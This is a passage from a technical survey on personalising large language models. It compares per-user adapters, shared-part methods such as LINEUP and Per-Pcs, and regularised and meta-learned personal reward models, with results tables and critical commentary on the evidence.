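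The study also included 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 pairs were used to fit the person's weights and the other 15 to test the result. The basis came entirely from simulated users. Volunteers preferred the personalised version of GPT-4o's answer to the default one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is good evidence that people liked the changes, but the study did not test answers fitted to somebody else's weights, so some of the 67% may come from changes that most people would have liked.

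## Building personal adapters from parts shared between people

One PEFT Per User trains a separate adapter for each person, so storage and training time grow with the number of users. Its rank-8 adapter for Llama-2-7B has 4.19 million weights, or about 8.4 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a million users need about 8.4 terabytes. A few large drives can hold that much, but training time is a bigger problem. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took about 20 seconds to train each person's adapter. At that rate, one graphics processor would need 237 days for a million people, and the operator would have to repeat much of the work as users' histories grew.

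A separately trained adapter also gains nothing from other people's data. If a thousand people like short, plain headlines, each adapter must learn this from one person's examples. Sharing parts could therefore reduce the training data needed as well as the storage, as a shared basis does for reward models. The methods in this section change the language model's weights or activations, though some also put the person's history in the prompt.

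### Serving many adapters

A merged adapter serves only one person, so a server with many users keeps one base model in the graphics processor's memory and applies the adapters separately. If 50 requests arrive together, it multiplies all 50 inputs by a shared matrix $W$ in one operation, then adds $B_uA_ux$ for each person $u$. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 8, computing $B_uA_ux$ takes 0.4% as many multiplications as computing $Wx$. Keeping the right adapters in memory is harder, because a thousand of them take up 8.4 gigabytes and the server must fetch any that aren't there from slower storage before it can answer.

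Tan, Zhang and colleagues timed requests to a 7-billion-parameter model. Requests took an average of 32 milliseconds without personalisation, 36 with a separate adapter, 45 with two retrieved items in the prompt, and 462 with the user's full history in the prompt. So using an adapter is much faster than using a very long prompt, but only slightly faster than using a short one.

### Combining adapters that already exist

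Personalized Soups, a method from 2023, trained an adapter for each of a few preferences, such as simple or expert language, and averaged the adapters that matched a person's stated wishes. With three pairs of opposite preferences, six adapters cover eight combinations, and with ten pairs, 20 adapters cover 1,024. The operator stores only the person's choices and doesn't need to train anything for a new user. But developers must decide in advance which preferences to offer, and an adapter for "concise answers" can't capture what a particular person finds concise.

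Later methods take the parts from other users' adapters. The merged correction to a weight matrix is

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \alpha_i B_i A_i,$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one. Averaging the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately would give a different result, because it adds terms such as $B_1A_2$, which combine halves of two people's adapters that were never trained together.

*Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) presents Per-Pcs, a method that splits adapters into smaller parts. Per-Pcs groups users by the content of their histories and trains an adapter for the most active user in each of 50 groups. Each pair of LoRA matrices in these adapters becomes a "piece". Per-Pcs then takes about 50 more training steps to give each piece a gate, a list of numbers that indicates which inputs the piece suits. To build an adapter for a new person, Per-Pcs runs their history through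 the model, compares the activations at each layer with the gates, and combines the best-matching pieces in a weighted sum. This requires no further training, and the operator stores only which pieces to use and their weights.

Per-Pcs raised accuracy on film tagging from 34.0% to 41.0%, while separately trained adapters reached 46.3%. On the other five LaMP tasks, it roughly matched or beat them. Tan, Liu and Jiang report that Per-Pcs needed about 38 times less storage and 7 times less computing time. It also worked about as well when the 50 users shared only 20% of their pieces.

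*MTA* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar bank of active users' adapters but then also trains on the new person's data. It finds the two bank users whose histories are most similar to the new person's and merges their whole adapters, weighted by similarity. The weights are often nearly equal. For example, similarities of 0.90 and 0.85 give weights of 51% and 49%. MTA then freezes the merged adapter and trains a rank-4 adapter on top, which the operator must store for each person.

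The test used people with short histories of 10 items for film tags and headlines, 50 for citations and paper titles, and 100 for ratings. MTA's headlines scored 0.240 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.214 for separate adapters. On film tags, MTA scored 44.4% and separate adapters 41.7%, but the published accuracies correspond to only 72 questions, so MTA's lead was two correct answers.

The contribution of the final training step is also hard to judge. Without the merge, the small adapter got 21 film tags right, with the same accuracy and F1 score as a prompt with one retrieved item. Ten examples allow only a handful of updates, so training probably hadn't changed any answers. Merging alone got 26 right, and merging followed by training got 32. Training had no visible effect on its own, so the six extra correct answers after a merge are odd, and with so few questions they may be due to chance.

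### Sharing the change and adding a small personal part

In *PerFit*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) adjust the hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network, and leave the weight matrices unchanged. They first compared hidden states for people's questions with and without relevant personal information in the prompt. The differences lay mostly in a few directions, and one shift was common to nearly everyone. That shift may not reflect a shared taste, since adding almost any personal text to a prompt might move the hidden states in a similar way.

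PerFit changes a hidden state $h$ to

$$h' = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

Here $Rh$ gives the position of $h$ along a few directions, and $Wh+b$ gives the position $h$ should have. $R^\top$ turns the difference into a correction to the full hidden state. Developers train one such shift on everybody's data, then, for each person, train another that starts from the result. The personal shift takes up between 0.13 and 1.6 megabytes at 16-bit precision, depending on the task.

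PerFit scored 63.0% on film tagging, compared with 60.0% for separate adapters, and 0.207 on headlines, compared with 0.191. On tweets it scored 0.525, slightly worse than separate adapters (0.539) and about the same as a single LoRA trained on everyone's pooled data (0.527). The shared shift contributed little to film tagging, where a personal shift of the same total size scored 62.0% without it.

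*CARD* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shares an adapter among each group of similar users and stores only a short vector for each person. The vector scales a set of shared adjustments to the model's next-token scores. A new user joins the nearest group, and only that user's vector is trained, using their history. On headlines, CARD scored 0.218, compared with 0.152 for separate adapters, 0.148 for the group adapter without a user vector, and 0.146 without personalisation.

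The training data may explain much of this benefit, although nearly all of it seems to be individual. Song and colleagues trained the vectors and the shared adjustments to prefer a person's own text to the group adapter's text for the same prompt. Any feature that distinguishes human writing from the model's would help with this, whoever the author is. One vector for everybody might therefore achieve much of the same gain.

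### Generating an adapter from a profile

Profile-to-PEFT, from Tan, Zhang and colleagues, uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The base model summarises the person's history, and a retriever adds items related to the current question. A frozen encoder turns this text into a list of numbers. For each place in the language model, the hypernetwork takes those numbers and the place's label and outputs the $A$ and $B$ matrices.

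During training, the hypernetwork builds an adapter from each person's earlier history, and the loss measures how well the adapted model predicts what that person did later. This is closer to real use than training the model to reproduce the examples that went into the adapter. The hypernetwork can then build an adapter for a new person without further training, and the operator can store that person's history and summary instead of personal weights.

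For new users drawn at random, Profile-to-PEFT averaged 58.0% on three classification tasks, compared with 56.8% for separate adapters and 57.5% for a prompt with the full history. On six writing tasks, its average ROUGE-1 was 0.322, compared with 0.301 for separate adapters and 0.310 for the prompt. Separate adapters predicted ratings much better, with an average error of 0.281, compared with 0.383 for Profile-to-PEFT.

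Generating an adapter took 0.57 seconds, compared with about 20 for training one. Training the hypernetwork took seven and a half hours, so it saves time overall only after about 1,450 users. But the full profile includes items retrieved for the current question, so using it requires a new adapter for each question. The published answering time of 40 milliseconds can't include all the work of making one. An operator could instead reuse an adapter made from the summary alone, which scored 56.2% on classification for users unlike those in training, compared with 58.1% for the full profile.

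### How much of an adapter is personal

In October 2026, Sui and colleagues examined separately trained adapters to see how much their contents overlap. They looked at the correction $D$ that an adapter makes to a weight matrix with 4,096 outputs. For each matrix, they set some users aside and found the 32 output directions that the other users' adapters relied on most. If these directions are the columns of $Q$, the share of a held-out user's correction that lies within them is

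$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\|Q^\top D\|^2}{\|D\|^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries, which the paper calls update energy. Thirty-two random directions would capture 32/4096, or 0.8%. The directions learned from other users captured 54% for film tags, 62% for news categories and tweets, and 68% for paper titles.

Coverage measures the size of a change, but a small change can matter more than a large one. Sui and colleagues therefore also measured how much strengthening each of eight shared directions would help or hurt on particular questions. The directions ranked more similarly across questions from the same person than across questions from different people. For film tags, the average rank correlation was 0.15 within a person and 0.01 between people. For news categories, it was 0.40 and 0.06. Even so, differences between one person's questions accounted for 83%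 of the variation on film tags and 61% on news. An adapter that stays the same for every question can't respond to those differences.

### How LINEUP works

LINEUP, the method that Sui and colleagues built on this analysis, selects shared parts according to both the person and the question. The parts come from a bank of 32 factors, each a rank-4 LoRA for the query and value matrices in every layer. After ordinary task training, LINEUP trains the whole bank on data from many people, without first making separate adapters.

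An encoder condenses a new person's history into 256 numbers, $e_u$. A learned matrix $W_H$ turns them into a score for each factor, $s_u = W_He_u$. LINEUP keeps the 4 highest-scoring factors for classification and ratings, or 16 for writing. When a question arrives, LINEUP encodes it as $e_x$ and adjusts the scores:

$$z = s_u + \lambda W_Q e_x.$$

Here $W_Q$ is another learned matrix, and $\lambda$ sets how much the question matters. The four highest-scoring of the remaining factors form the adapter. Their weights come from a softmax, so a factor with score $z$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(z)$. For example, scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give weights of 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. Each factor has rank 4, so the combined correction has rank at most 16.

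The only part trained on the new person's data is a user vector $c_u$ of eight numbers. At one to three middle layers, LINEUP changes the hidden states of selected tokens to

$$h' = h + V_\ell c_u,$$

where everyone shares the matrix $V_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. The encoded history supplies an initial guess for $c_u$. Ten training steps on the person's examples then refine it, with a penalty for moving far from the guess.

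The eight numbers take 16 bytes, excluding the encoded history that LINEUP needs for every question, but 256 more numbers would add only 512 bytes. The next table uses Sui and colleagues' sizes, which exclude the base model's weights. All are for Llama-2-7B, but they come from two tasks.

| Method | Shared by everyone | Stored per person | Total for a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 13 MB | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
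| Per-Pcs, storing finished adapters | 908 MB | 16.8 MB | 16.8 TB |
| MTA | 2.0 GB | 20 MB | 20 TB |
| PerFit | 2.4 MB | 1.6 MB | 1.6 TB |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 615 MB | No weights | 615 MB plus profiles |
| LINEUP | 151 MB | 16 bytes | 167 MB plus encoded histories |

The Per-Pcs figure overstates the storage that method needs, because it stores piece numbers and weights and can rebuild the adapter when needed. With 50 users' pieces in the pool, even a weight for every piece would take only around ten kilobytes per person. MTA's figure is larger than the one for separate adapters, despite MTA's lower rank. It matches the size of a rank-4 adapter that covers all the main weight matrices in each layer instead of two.

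LINEUP may also be easier to serve. All 32 factors can stay in memory, so the server never has to fetch a large adapter for the next person. But an operator can't merge the adapter in advance, because it changes with each question.

### Results on six tasks

Sui and colleagues reran the earlier methods on Llama-2-7B and averaged the results of three training runs. They used LaMP's most active users, none of whom contributed to LINEUP's shared training. The table gives accuracy for film tags and news categories, average error for ratings, and ROUGE-1 for the writing tasks.

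| Task | No personal data | One retrieved item | Separate adapters | Per-Pcs | MTA | PerFit | Profile-to-PEFT | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tag | 0.470 | 0.552 | 0.619 | 0.503 | 0.526 | 0.632 | 0.521 | 0.645 |
| News category | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.801 | – | – | 0.818 | 0.804 | 0.822 |
| Rating (lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.217 | 0.204 | 0.172 | 0.215 | 0.152 |
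| Headline | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.187 | 0.218 | 0.207 | 0.213 | 0.222 |
| Paper title | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.482 | 0.537 | 0.524 | 0.518 | 0.564 |
| Tweet rewriting | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.522 | – | 0.526 | 0.548 | 0.594 |

LINEUP did best on every task, and also beat separate adapters on three tasks with longer texts, such as product reviews (0.402 against 0.346). But some of the LaMP tests are small. The rating test had only 112 ratings, on which LINEUP's errors added up to about 17 stars, compared with 20 for separate adapters and 25 with no personal data. The paper's error margins cover variation between training runs, but not variation from the choice of test questions. The film tag result is more reliable because it covers 3,302 questions, though from only 100 people.

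The paper also tested LINEUP with parts removed. One version gave each person a random set of factors but still used the history and the question to score the factors within that set. The next version in the table chose factors based on the history and ignored the question. Each later row adds a part to the row above.

| Version | Film tag accuracy | Paper title ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task training only | 0.470 | 0.477 |
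| Random set of factors for each person | 0.497 | 0.492 |
| Factors chosen by history alone | 0.585 | 0.523 |
| Question also considered | 0.634 | 0.549 |
| User vector guessed from history | 0.639 | 0.555 |
| User vector trained on the person's examples | 0.645 | 0.564 |

Most of the gain comes from the choice of factors. The user vector adds 1.1 points on film tags, and only about half of that comes from training the vector. Most of the information about the person enters through the encoded history, so the result doesn't mean that eight numbers are enough to describe someone's taste.

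### Short histories

Sui and colleagues also used only each person's earliest records, keeping the questions the same. This table shows accuracy on news categories, where a full history averages 220 records.

| Method | 1 record | 8 records | 32 records | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal data | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| One retrieved item | 0.750 | 0.770 | 0.788 | 0.817 |
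| PerFit | 0.679 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.818 |
| Separate adapters | 0.793 | 0.793 | 0.793 | 0.801 |
| LINEUP | 0.806 | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.822 |

PerFit nearly matched LINEUP when given full histories, but with 32 records or fewer it did worse than an unpersonalised model. Its personal shift has about 790,000 weights on this task, which may be too many to fit to so few examples. Sharing a first stage doesn't protect a method if the personal stage can still overfit. LINEUP's eight numbers leave much less room for overfitting.

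The paper's theory gives a condition for when training one of the eight numbers should help. In a simplified model with a quadratic loss, training improves on the initial guess when

$$(q + 2\rho)\,d^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Here $d^2$ is the average squared distance between the guess and the best value, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the examples and $n$ is their number. The loss depends more sharply on the number when $q$ is larger, and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the guess. With a quarter as many examples, a person has to differ from the guess by twice as much before training is worthwhile. (Meta-learning and PAC-Bayes methods address the same trade-off in other ways.)

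### Common taste or task skill

The overlap between people's adapters could have two causes. People may share tastes, so an adapter that suits one person partly suits another. Or each adapter may be learning something about the task that the base model still lacks, such as how long a headline should be. In that case, better training on pooled data would give everyone the same benefit without using anyone's personal history.

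Sui and colleagues tested the simplest form of the task explanation by removing the output directions used by the task adapter, which had already learned from pooled data, and measuring coverage again. Coverage fell by less than one percentage point on every task. Personal adapters therefore aren't just repeating the task adapter's changes, but they could still be learning more of the task in other directions.

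In a stronger control, the team pooled everyone's examples, dealt them out at random to imaginary users with histories of the same lengths, and trained an adapter for each. Directions from these adapters captured between 38% and 54% of real held-out users' corrections, 14 to 21 percentage points less than directions from real users. So roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the coverage doesn't depend on each history belonging to one person. That portion could still include tastes that nearly everyone shares, because mixing the examples preserves them.

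The rest depends on grouping examples by person, but some of it may be simple habits such as using the same film tag repeatedly. To control for such habits with film tags and news categories, the team calculated the average change to the hidden states that would make each label more likely, then removed those directions. What remained of a person's history still pointed towards better answers to their new questions. Histories from random strangers, or from strangers with a similar mix of labels, showed no reliable benefit. This is the paper's best evidence that something personal carries over to new prompts, though it comes from small adjustments to hidden states and not from LINEUP's final scores. Eight shared directions per layer preserved only about a third of the effect.

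On the headline task, however, a separate adapter trained on just one of an author's headlines scored 0.215, almost the same as the 0.216 for an adapter trained on the full history, which averages 270 items. The unpersonalised model scored 0.186. One headline can't reveal much about an author's style, so nearly all of the gain on this task probably comes from something other than learning the individual's taste.

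The earlier papers show similar signs. On product ratings, Per-Pcs and separately trained adapters both had an average error of 0.262, compared with 0.645 for the unpersonalised model. But Tan, Liu and Jiang also report an error of only 0.336 for a non-personalised prompt with a random history item. The base model had learned the task from prompts that contained retrieved items, so it may have performed worse without one, and the adapters may have corrected for this.

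MTA skips task training on pooled data, so the adapters in its bank must encode both the task and their owners' preferences, and either could explain the benefit of merging two of them. In Sui and colleagues' test on short histories, separate adapters, which did have task training, beat MTA on headlines, the opposite of Li and colleagues' result. With eight records per person, MTA scored 0.200 and separate adapters scored 0.215.

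Tan, Zhang and colleagues also tested their hypernetwork with the wrong profiles. On classification, it scored 58.1% with the correct profile, 57.0% with a random user's profile and 53.5% with a shuffled profile, compared with 53.2% for the unpersonalised model. The random profile preserved most of the gain and the shuffled one almost none, so the two controls support different conclusions about how much of the gain depends on the person. On writing, most of the gain disappeared with either wrong profile.

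For LINEUP, the random sets of factors are a rough control for the bank's extra capacity. On film tags, they gained only 2.7 points, compared with 17.5 for the full method, even though the history and the question still set the weights within each set. Choosing the factors by history therefore matters a great deal on that task. Sui and colleagues did not report LINEUP's scores with another person's history, or with factors chosen by the question alone. Both results would help show how much of the gain comes from capturing personal taste and how much from modelling the task better.

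### People unlike anyone in the shared pool

Sharing parts limits what a method can learn about an unusual person. Per-Pcs can only recombine pieces from its 50 users, and LINEUP can only use its 32 factors and the hidden-state changes in its shared matrices. More examples from the person won't add a direction that these parts lack. In the LINEUP analysis, an average of 32% to 46% of held-out users' corrections lay outside the 32 shared directions, though averages don't show which users lose most. The portion outside may include both noise and what makes a person different.

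PerFit and MTA are less restricted because each person's final stage can learn new directions. PerFit's results with short histories show that this helps only with enough examples. Li and colleagues warn that MTA's bank may have no suitable match for people with very distinctive styles, and that a fixed bank can become outdated as interests change.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues tested Profile-to-PEFT on users with unusual profiles. They grouped people by profile, kept small and isolated groups out of training, and used those groups as the test set. The averages below cover the same tasks as before.

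| Method | Classification, random users | Classification, unusual users | Writing, random users | Writing, unusual users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.505 | 0.532 | 0.287 | 0.294 |
| Full history in the prompt | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.310 | 0.334 |
| Separate adapters | 0.568 | 0.528 | 0.301 | 0.305 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.322 | 0.326 |

Profile-to-PEFT's gain on classification fell from 7.5 points for random users to 4.9 for unusual ones, while its gain on writing hardly changed. Separate adapters don't depend on the pool, yet their gain on classification disappeared for unusual users, so the difficulty must come partly from these users' data or questions. An isolated profile may also reflect an unusual subject, such as an obscure research field, more than an unusual taste.

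The mix of people in the shared training data mattered more than their number. When Tan, Zhang and colleagues drew training users from 50 groups instead of 10, the classification F1 score for unusual users rose from about 0.51 to 0.56. Using all the available users instead of 20% of them made almost no difference. An operator building a shared pool should therefore look for kinds of people the pool lacks before adding more of those it already has. For anyone with a long history, the operator can also train a separate adapter and compare it with the one built from shared parts on that person's most recent examples.

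## Avoiding overfitting when a person has given few examples

Suppose someone compares ten pairs of answers that differ only in length and picks the shorter one eight times. A model that fitted this data exactly would estimate that they prefer short answers 80% of the time, but about 11% of people with no preference would choose at least that unevenly by chance. Among a thousand people who don't care about length, around 110 would seem to have a clear preference, and the model would change its answers for all 110.

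Shrinkage guards against this by pulling each person's estimate towards a prior, which is an estimate made before seeing that person's choices. Suppose people on average have no preference about length, and we treat this knowledge as worth ten observations. We then add five imaginary choices each way to the person's record, which makes 13 short answers out of 20, or 65%. In general, if a person makes $n$ choices with an observed rate $\hat p$, and the prior rate $p_0$ is worth $m$ observations, the estimate is

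$$p = \frac{n}{n+m}\,\hat p + \frac{m}{n+m}\,p_0.$$

A hundred choices at the same rate would bring the estimate to 77%, because the person's own record would then far outweigh the prior.

The best value of $m$ depends on how much people differ. Ten is about right if their true rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points. With $m = 0$, a person who chose the short answer in both of two comparisons would get an estimate of 100%. With $m = 1{,}000$, the ten choices would move the estimate only to 50.3%, and everyone would in effect get the pooled model.

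Even a well-chosen prior makes estimates less accurate for people with unusual tastes. In the example, shrinkage halves the typical error for someone with no preference, from 16 points to 8. But for someone who would pick the shorter answer 95% of the time, the shrunken estimate averages 72.5%, which is 22.5 points too low. The raw count would typically be off by about 7 points.

### Staying near a shared starting point

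The same arithmetic applies to an adapter. Take a single weight $\theta$ with a shared starting value $\theta_0$, and suppose that the average loss on a person's $K$ examples is lowest at $\hat\theta$ and rises around it as $\frac{h}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^2$. If we add a penalty of $\frac{c}{2K}(\theta-\theta_0)^2$ for leaving the starting value, the lowest point moves to

$$\theta = \frac{K}{K+m}\,\hat\theta + \frac{m}{K+m}\,\theta_0, \qquad m = \frac{c}{h}.$$

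The shrinkage formula applies here too, so with $m = 10$, ten examples move the weight halfway to the value that fits them best. The formula is only a guide, because a real adapter has millions of interacting weights. Stopping training after a few steps has a similar effect, because the weights have little time to move.

If the pull towards the shared model is too weak, the adapter memorises coincidences, such as a phrase that appears in two of the five examples. If it is too strong, everybody gets nearly the same answers, which is easier to miss because a model that has learned nothing about a person shows no sign of overfitting to them.

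### Learning where to start

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which learns a starting point for personal reward models. Like LoRe, MRM scores answers with a weighted sum of basis scores. It trains the starting weights $w_0$ so that one small update adapts them well to each of many different people.

For each person in the shared training data, MRM puts 10% of the choices in a support set and 90% in a query set. An inner loop starts from $w_0$ and takes one training step on the support set. An outer loop then measures the loss of the updated weights on the query set, and adjusts $w_0$ and the basis scores $\phi$ to reduce it. The whole objective is

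$$\min_{w_0,\,\phi}\; \sum_u a_u\, \mathcal{L}^{\text{query}}_u\big(w_0 - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}^{\text{support}}_u(w_0)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss and $\eta$ is the step size. A starting point that leads to memorising will do badly, because the query set contains choices that the inner step never used. The factor $a_u$ is larger for people with a high query loss, which stops the outer loop from serving only the majority. A new person's weights begin at $w_0$ and take the same kind of step on the few choices available.

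On PRISM, fitting each person's weights without meta-learning gave 63.1% accuracy for new people, which was worse than the pooled model's 64.2%. MRM reached 64.9%. On Reddit TL;DR, where each new person supplied 50 pairs, it scored 69.0% and the pooled model 67.8%. (A newer underlying reward model added another 0.3 to 0.6 points to MRM, but the pooled baseline didn't have that advantage.)

It isn't clear how much of this small gain comes from personalisation. MRM uses two basis scores. With only one, a person's weight could rescale the scores but couldn't change their order unless it was negative, so nearly everyone would get the same ranking. Cai and colleagues found that going from one basis score to two helped only slightly, and that adding more made no noticeable difference.

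The extra weight for hard-to-predict people may also mostly reflect noise rather than unusual tastes. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for everybody and each person had nine test pairs, a typical number for PRISM, chance alone would produce an average accuracy of about 37% for the worst-predicted tenth and about 53% for the worst half. The observed accuracies are close to these. Among new people on PRISM, the worst tenth averaged 37.9%, and MRM's figure for the worst half was 53.2%.

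### Sizing the update to the evidence

PAC-Bayes-regularized Meta-LoRA, from Wang and colleagues, changes the language model's weights through an adapter. Meta-learning again supplies the starting point, but the method also sets how strongly each new adapter is pulled back towards it. For $K$ examples, the training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \hat{\mathcal{L}}(\theta) + \frac{1+\alpha H}{K} \sum_{\ell} \frac{\Delta\theta_\ell^{\top} F_\ell\, \Delta\theta_\ell}{2\sigma_\ell^2}.$$

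Here $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ is the average loss on the examples, and $\Delta\theta_\ell$ is how far the adapter has moved in layer $\ell$. $F_\ell$ increases the penalty on the weights to which that loss is most sensitive, and $\sigma_\ell^2$ sets how freely each layer may move. $H$ measures the starting model's uncertainty about the next token, from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $H = 0.3$, the factor in front of the sum is 1.3 for one example, 0.26 for five and 0.13 for ten. Uncertainty matters less than the number of examples, since it can at most double this factor.

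The division by $K$ comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. The limit loosens as the weights move further from a starting point chosen in advance, and tightens as the number of examples grows. With five examples it is almost useless, because on a loss scale from 0 to 1, at 95% confidence, it allows a gap of 0.69 even if the adapter hasn't moved at all. It also applies to a model with randomly perturbed weights, not to the adapter that people would use. Wang and colleagues therefore use the theory to choose the form of the penalty and don't claim a guarantee for the finished adapter.

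The method was tested mainly on new topics, using five examples from each, which were questions with suitable answers rather than preference pairs. A shared model with a written profile of the person and a learned token describing the topic, but no update to the adapter, won 63.4% of comparisons with reference answers. This is the study's closest equivalent to a pooled baseline, though it includes profile prompting. Ordinary Meta-LoRA, which has the same learned starting point but not the pull, won 68.4%, and the full method won 73.2%. Replacing the division by $K$ with a constant lowered the full method's result to 69.6%.

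In a test on the training topics, the win rate was 69.6% with $\alpha = 0$, 72.9% with $\alpha = 1$ and 70.4% with $\alpha = 2$, so pulling too little or too much lowered it. Small differences in this study deserve some caution, though. The version with only a written profile won 55.8% of comparisons in the test without examples and 59.3% in the test with them, even though, according to its description, it doesn't use the five examples.

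### Carrying uncertainty into the reward

An estimate of 65% based on ten choices deserves less confidence than one based on a thousand. VRF (variational reward factorization), the basis method from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, tracks this uncertainty by representing each person as a bell-shaped distribution over possible tastes. An encoder turns each of the person's preference pairs into such a distribution, and VRF combines them, giving more weight to the narrower ones.

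VRF then compares the person's distribution with a shared set of taste distributions, one for each basis score. Closer matches get larger weights $w_k$. If $\Delta\phi_k$ is the difference between two answers on basis score $k$, VRF computes the weighted average difference $\mu$ and the weighted variance $s^2$ around it. Its training loss uses the probability

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

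Suppose answer A leads by three points on one basis score and trails by one on another. For a person matched entirely to the first, $\mu = 3$ and $s^2 = 0$, so the probability that they prefer A is 95%. For a person matched equally to both, $\mu = 1$ and $s^2 = 4$. Ordinary Bradley–Terry would give 73%, and VRF gives 65%. Pairs with a large variance also have less effect on training.

The full training objective adds a term that keeps the shared tastes distinct and another that penalises people's distributions when they differ from those tastes. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy on all three datasets, as did setting it to 100 times its chosen strength.

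VRF's adjustment makes predictions more cautious, but it never changes which of two answers scores higher, because dividing $\mu$ by a positive number can't change its sign. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from better training. The clearest direct benefit is better calibrated probabilities. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 points for the pooled model to 2.7 for VRF.

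Someone whose two hundred choices clearly show an equal liking for two styles also gets a large variance $s^2$, as does someone about whom the model has little information. Developers might want to separate these cases. More data wouldn't remove the caution in the first.

### Labelling answers that nobody judged

Generating answers is easier than collecting people's judgements of them. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses pseudo-labels, a reward model's own confident predictions about unjudged answers, as extra training data for each person.

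Ordinary reward models can't label a single answer reliably, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, but the rejected answer to the first prompt scores far above the preferred answer to the second, so no single cut-off separates good answers from bad ones. PerSPL penalises the square of each pair's average score, which pushes the average towards zero. In this example, perfect centring would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5.

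PerSPL then works in rounds:

1. It trains the reward model on the real preference pairs, with the centring penalty.
2. For each person, it fits a rising curve from an answer's score to the probability that the person would have chosen an answer with that score.
3. It applies the curve to a shared pool of unjudged answers. With a threshold of 80%, answers above 80% count as liked, answers below 20% count as disliked, and the rest are left out.
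4. It trains the model again from scratch on the real pairs and pseudo-labels together, then repeats the labelling.

From the second round, the objective is

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real pairs}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pseudo-labels}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{centring}}.$$

Pseudo-labels contain no new information about the person's taste. If the person's eight choices favoured short answers by chance and the first model learned this as a preference, it will label hundreds of short answers as liked and then be trained on its own error. The confidence threshold doesn't prevent this, because an overfitted model can assign wrong labels with high confidence.

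In the ablations, adding pseudo-labels to a model that already had centring raised accuracy for new people by only 0 to 0.6 points across four tests on HelpSteer2 and Reddit TL;DR. The gain for seen people was 0.5 to 1.8 points. For a new person, PerSPL keeps the shared basis fixed and fits only a few weights, so there may be little left for extra data to improve. Without centring, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy for new people by as much as 7 points.

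Xu and colleagues also flipped some of the labels on purpose. PerSPL's lead over MRM grew as more labels were flipped, and was largest, at 6.7 points, when half were wrong. At that level the labels contain no information about individual preferences, so PerSPL's lead can't come from learning those preferences better.

### Results for new people

The table compares each reward model with the pooled model from the same paper. HelpSteer2, like PersonalLLM, has simulated users. Each HelpSteer2 user is a different weighting of human ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Chatbot Arena contains real people's choices between chatbots' answers. Each accuracy column shows the pooled model first and the personal method second.

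| Method and dataset | People, seen / new | Training pairs each, seen / new | Seen people | New people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRM, PRISM | About 643 / 643 | Pairs from about 3 conversations | 64.3% → 64.8% | 64.2% → 64.9% |
| MRM, Reddit TL;DR | 20 / 20 | 100 / 50 | 67.8% → 68.7% | 67.8% → 69.0% |
| VRF, PRISM | 623 / 623 | About 9 / 10 | 60.0% → 62.1% | 60.2% → 61.6% |
| VRF, Reddit TL;DR | 20 / 20 | 150 / 50 | 61.5% → 63.3% | 60.4% → 62.4% |
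| VRF, PersonalLLM (most diverse) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 45 / 9 | 90.3% → 95.6% | 90.5% → 95.1% |
| PerSPL, Reddit TL;DR | 20 / 20 | 100 / 50 | 63.2% → 70.7% | 64.3% → 70.1% |
| PerSPL, Chatbot Arena | 19 / 19 | 25 / 12 | 80.3% → 83.0% | 78.1% → 81.0% |
| PerSPL, HelpSteer2 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 10 | 63.0% → 71.6% | 63.2% → 71.2% |

These methods help new people about as much as seen people, without the large drop that VPL and PAL showed in Bose and colleagues' test. For real people, though, most of the gains are only one or two points. PerSPL's gain of nearly six points on Reddit TL;DR is largely due to a weak baseline, since Cai and colleagues' pooled model scored 67.8% with the same numbers of people and pairs. On HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues' pooled model did worse than the reward model it was built on, which scored 67.4% for new people without further training. The lead on Chatbot Arena was measured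 on 571 test comparisons, split between seen and new people, so chance could explain much of it.

A better pooled model can help more than personalisation. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues' pooled model beat VRF by more than two points, probably because it builds on a much larger reward model. When there are only a few choices from each person, it is better to improve the pooled model first.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on new people without giving it any history. It won 43.5% of comparisons, against 20.7% for the best alternative. Because the method had no information about each person, this large gain must have come from the shared model and the description of the topic rather than from learning the person's taste.

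### Results for new topics

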